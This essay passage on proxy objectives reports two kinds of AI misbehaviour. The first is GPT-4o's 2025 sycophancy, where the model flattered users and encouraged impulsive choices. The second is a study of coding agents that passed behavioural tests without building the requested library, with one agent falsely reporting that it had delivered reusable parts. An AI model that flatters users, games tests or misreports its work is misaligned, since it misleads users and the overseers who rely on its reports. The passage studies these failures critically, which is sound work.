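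Changing the weights could therefore help, but the larger problem is a lack of data on what users value. Platforms ask some users whether they value particular posts, and many use the answers in ranking, but these answers are much rarer than clicks. Advertising revenue also gives platforms a reason to prefer time spent, so the gap between what they optimize and what users value may partly reflect what companies want rather than what they can measure.

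### Ratings that favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

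OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering reply by 0.12. Adding either signal leaves the honest reply 0.08 ahead, but adding both puts the flattering reply 0.04 ahead. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal this reversal.

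OpenAI's standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's initial explanation, says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback.

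Ratings alone can't represent honest helpfulness, because a user may give a thumbs-up to bad advice they wanted to hear as well as to good advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI was already combining several signals, and the main one had apparently limited sycophancy before the update. The failure therefore seems to have come mostly from combining the signals badly, and OpenAI had no evaluation in place to catch it.

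For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, and that sycophancy occurred 69% to 75% less often in early tests with real users. The lower score may partly reflect training on that kind of score, but it shows that OpenAI could measure and penalise at least some sycophancy.

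Before training, OpenAI could have checked the combined reward by writing pairs of honest and flattering replies and seeing which scored higher. Its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

### Passing the tests without building the library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied a proxy that replaced the intended goal while agents were working, with no further training. The researchers asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework as a library of reusable components. They measured the result with 222 tests of how the table behaved in a demonstration app.

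In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and learn which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code. One agent never ran them and passed 161. The other 11 runs ended with scores of 221 or 222.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether four features, such as sorting and column resizing, came from the library. In seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one feature directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent wrote everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, but reported that it had delivered reusable parts.

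To confirm these findings, they replaced library functions with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the app still passed all 29 resizing tests, so it can't have been using the library's resizing code. In a Claude run with an equally good score, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. This check resembles the vacuity test for logical specifications.

Ma and colleagues call the tests honest because a correct library passes all of them. But tests that observe only the app's behaviour cannot show where the code is, so they cannot represent the goal "build a reusable library". Adding a check on the code solves the problem, as does testing the library in an app that the agent didn't write. The researchers could also have exposed the problem before running any agent by building an app that worked without a library and confirming that it passed.

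The agents' motives are less clear. One planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. But agents that described complete libraries in their final reports may not have noticed that the libraries were missing. The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

### How many of these goals were inexpressible

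None of these five objectives was beyond every signal that the designers could have used.

| Case | Could a signal of the same kind express the goal? | What would have helped | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes | A reward for finishing | Bad choice |
| Health costs | No, if costs are the only label | A label based on illness | Bad choice |
| Engagement | No, if session length is the only data | Asking users what they value | Missing measurement |
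| GPT-4o | Probably, with other signals or weights | A measure of sycophancy | Bad choice and missing measurement |
| Coding library | No, if tests observe only the app | A check on the code | Inexpressible by those tests |

Cost labels, session lengths and app tests each leave out information the objective depends on, as right-or-wrong grading does when it gives a model no credit for admitting ignorance. In each case the designer could add at least some of the missing information. The boat race is more like the driving rewards that ranked crashing above staying parked, where the designers already had all the information they needed.

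Five cases can't show how common each fault is, and they probably understate how often a training signal cannot represent the goal. People discovered these failures by comparing the proxy with something closer to the goal, such as illness or users' own answers. When nobody can measure anything closer to the goal, the same kind of failure may never be discovered.

### Success by the wrong measure

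These failures usually go unnoticed because training does improve the measure it optimises. The boat beat human scores, the health algorithm predicted costs accurately, Twitter's users stayed longer, GPT-4o's testers liked the update, and the coding agents passed nearly every test. More training or a better optimiser would have improved most of these numbers without exposing the problem. A proxy can go unnoticed even when a theorem appears to justify it. Researchers published counterexamples to the 2014 reward for Rabin automata only in 2018.

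Designers can still have good reason to use proxies. In its account of the boat race, OpenAI accepts that proxies often work well, and in its account of GPT-4o, it describes a thumbs-down as a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme aimed partly to save money and patients with high future costs might benefit most. Most of the critics that Milli and colleagues cite want platforms to supplement engagement data, not discard it. In the coding study, four of the runs with access to the tests produced both a working library and a perfect score, while none of the runs without access produced both.

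Using a proxy to train a system is riskier than using it to compare a few finished systems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards "unhackable" if switching policies can never raise one while lowering the other. When the system can follow any policy, including those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. If the choice is among a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. A good correlation between a proxy and the goal therefore does not guarantee that training on the proxy is safe.

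A designer who trains on a proxy needs to keep checking it against a measure that training doesn't use. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases because of testers' concerns, even when the numerical results look good. It also began using its sycophancy score as a reward, so the score is no longer an independent check on the models it trains.
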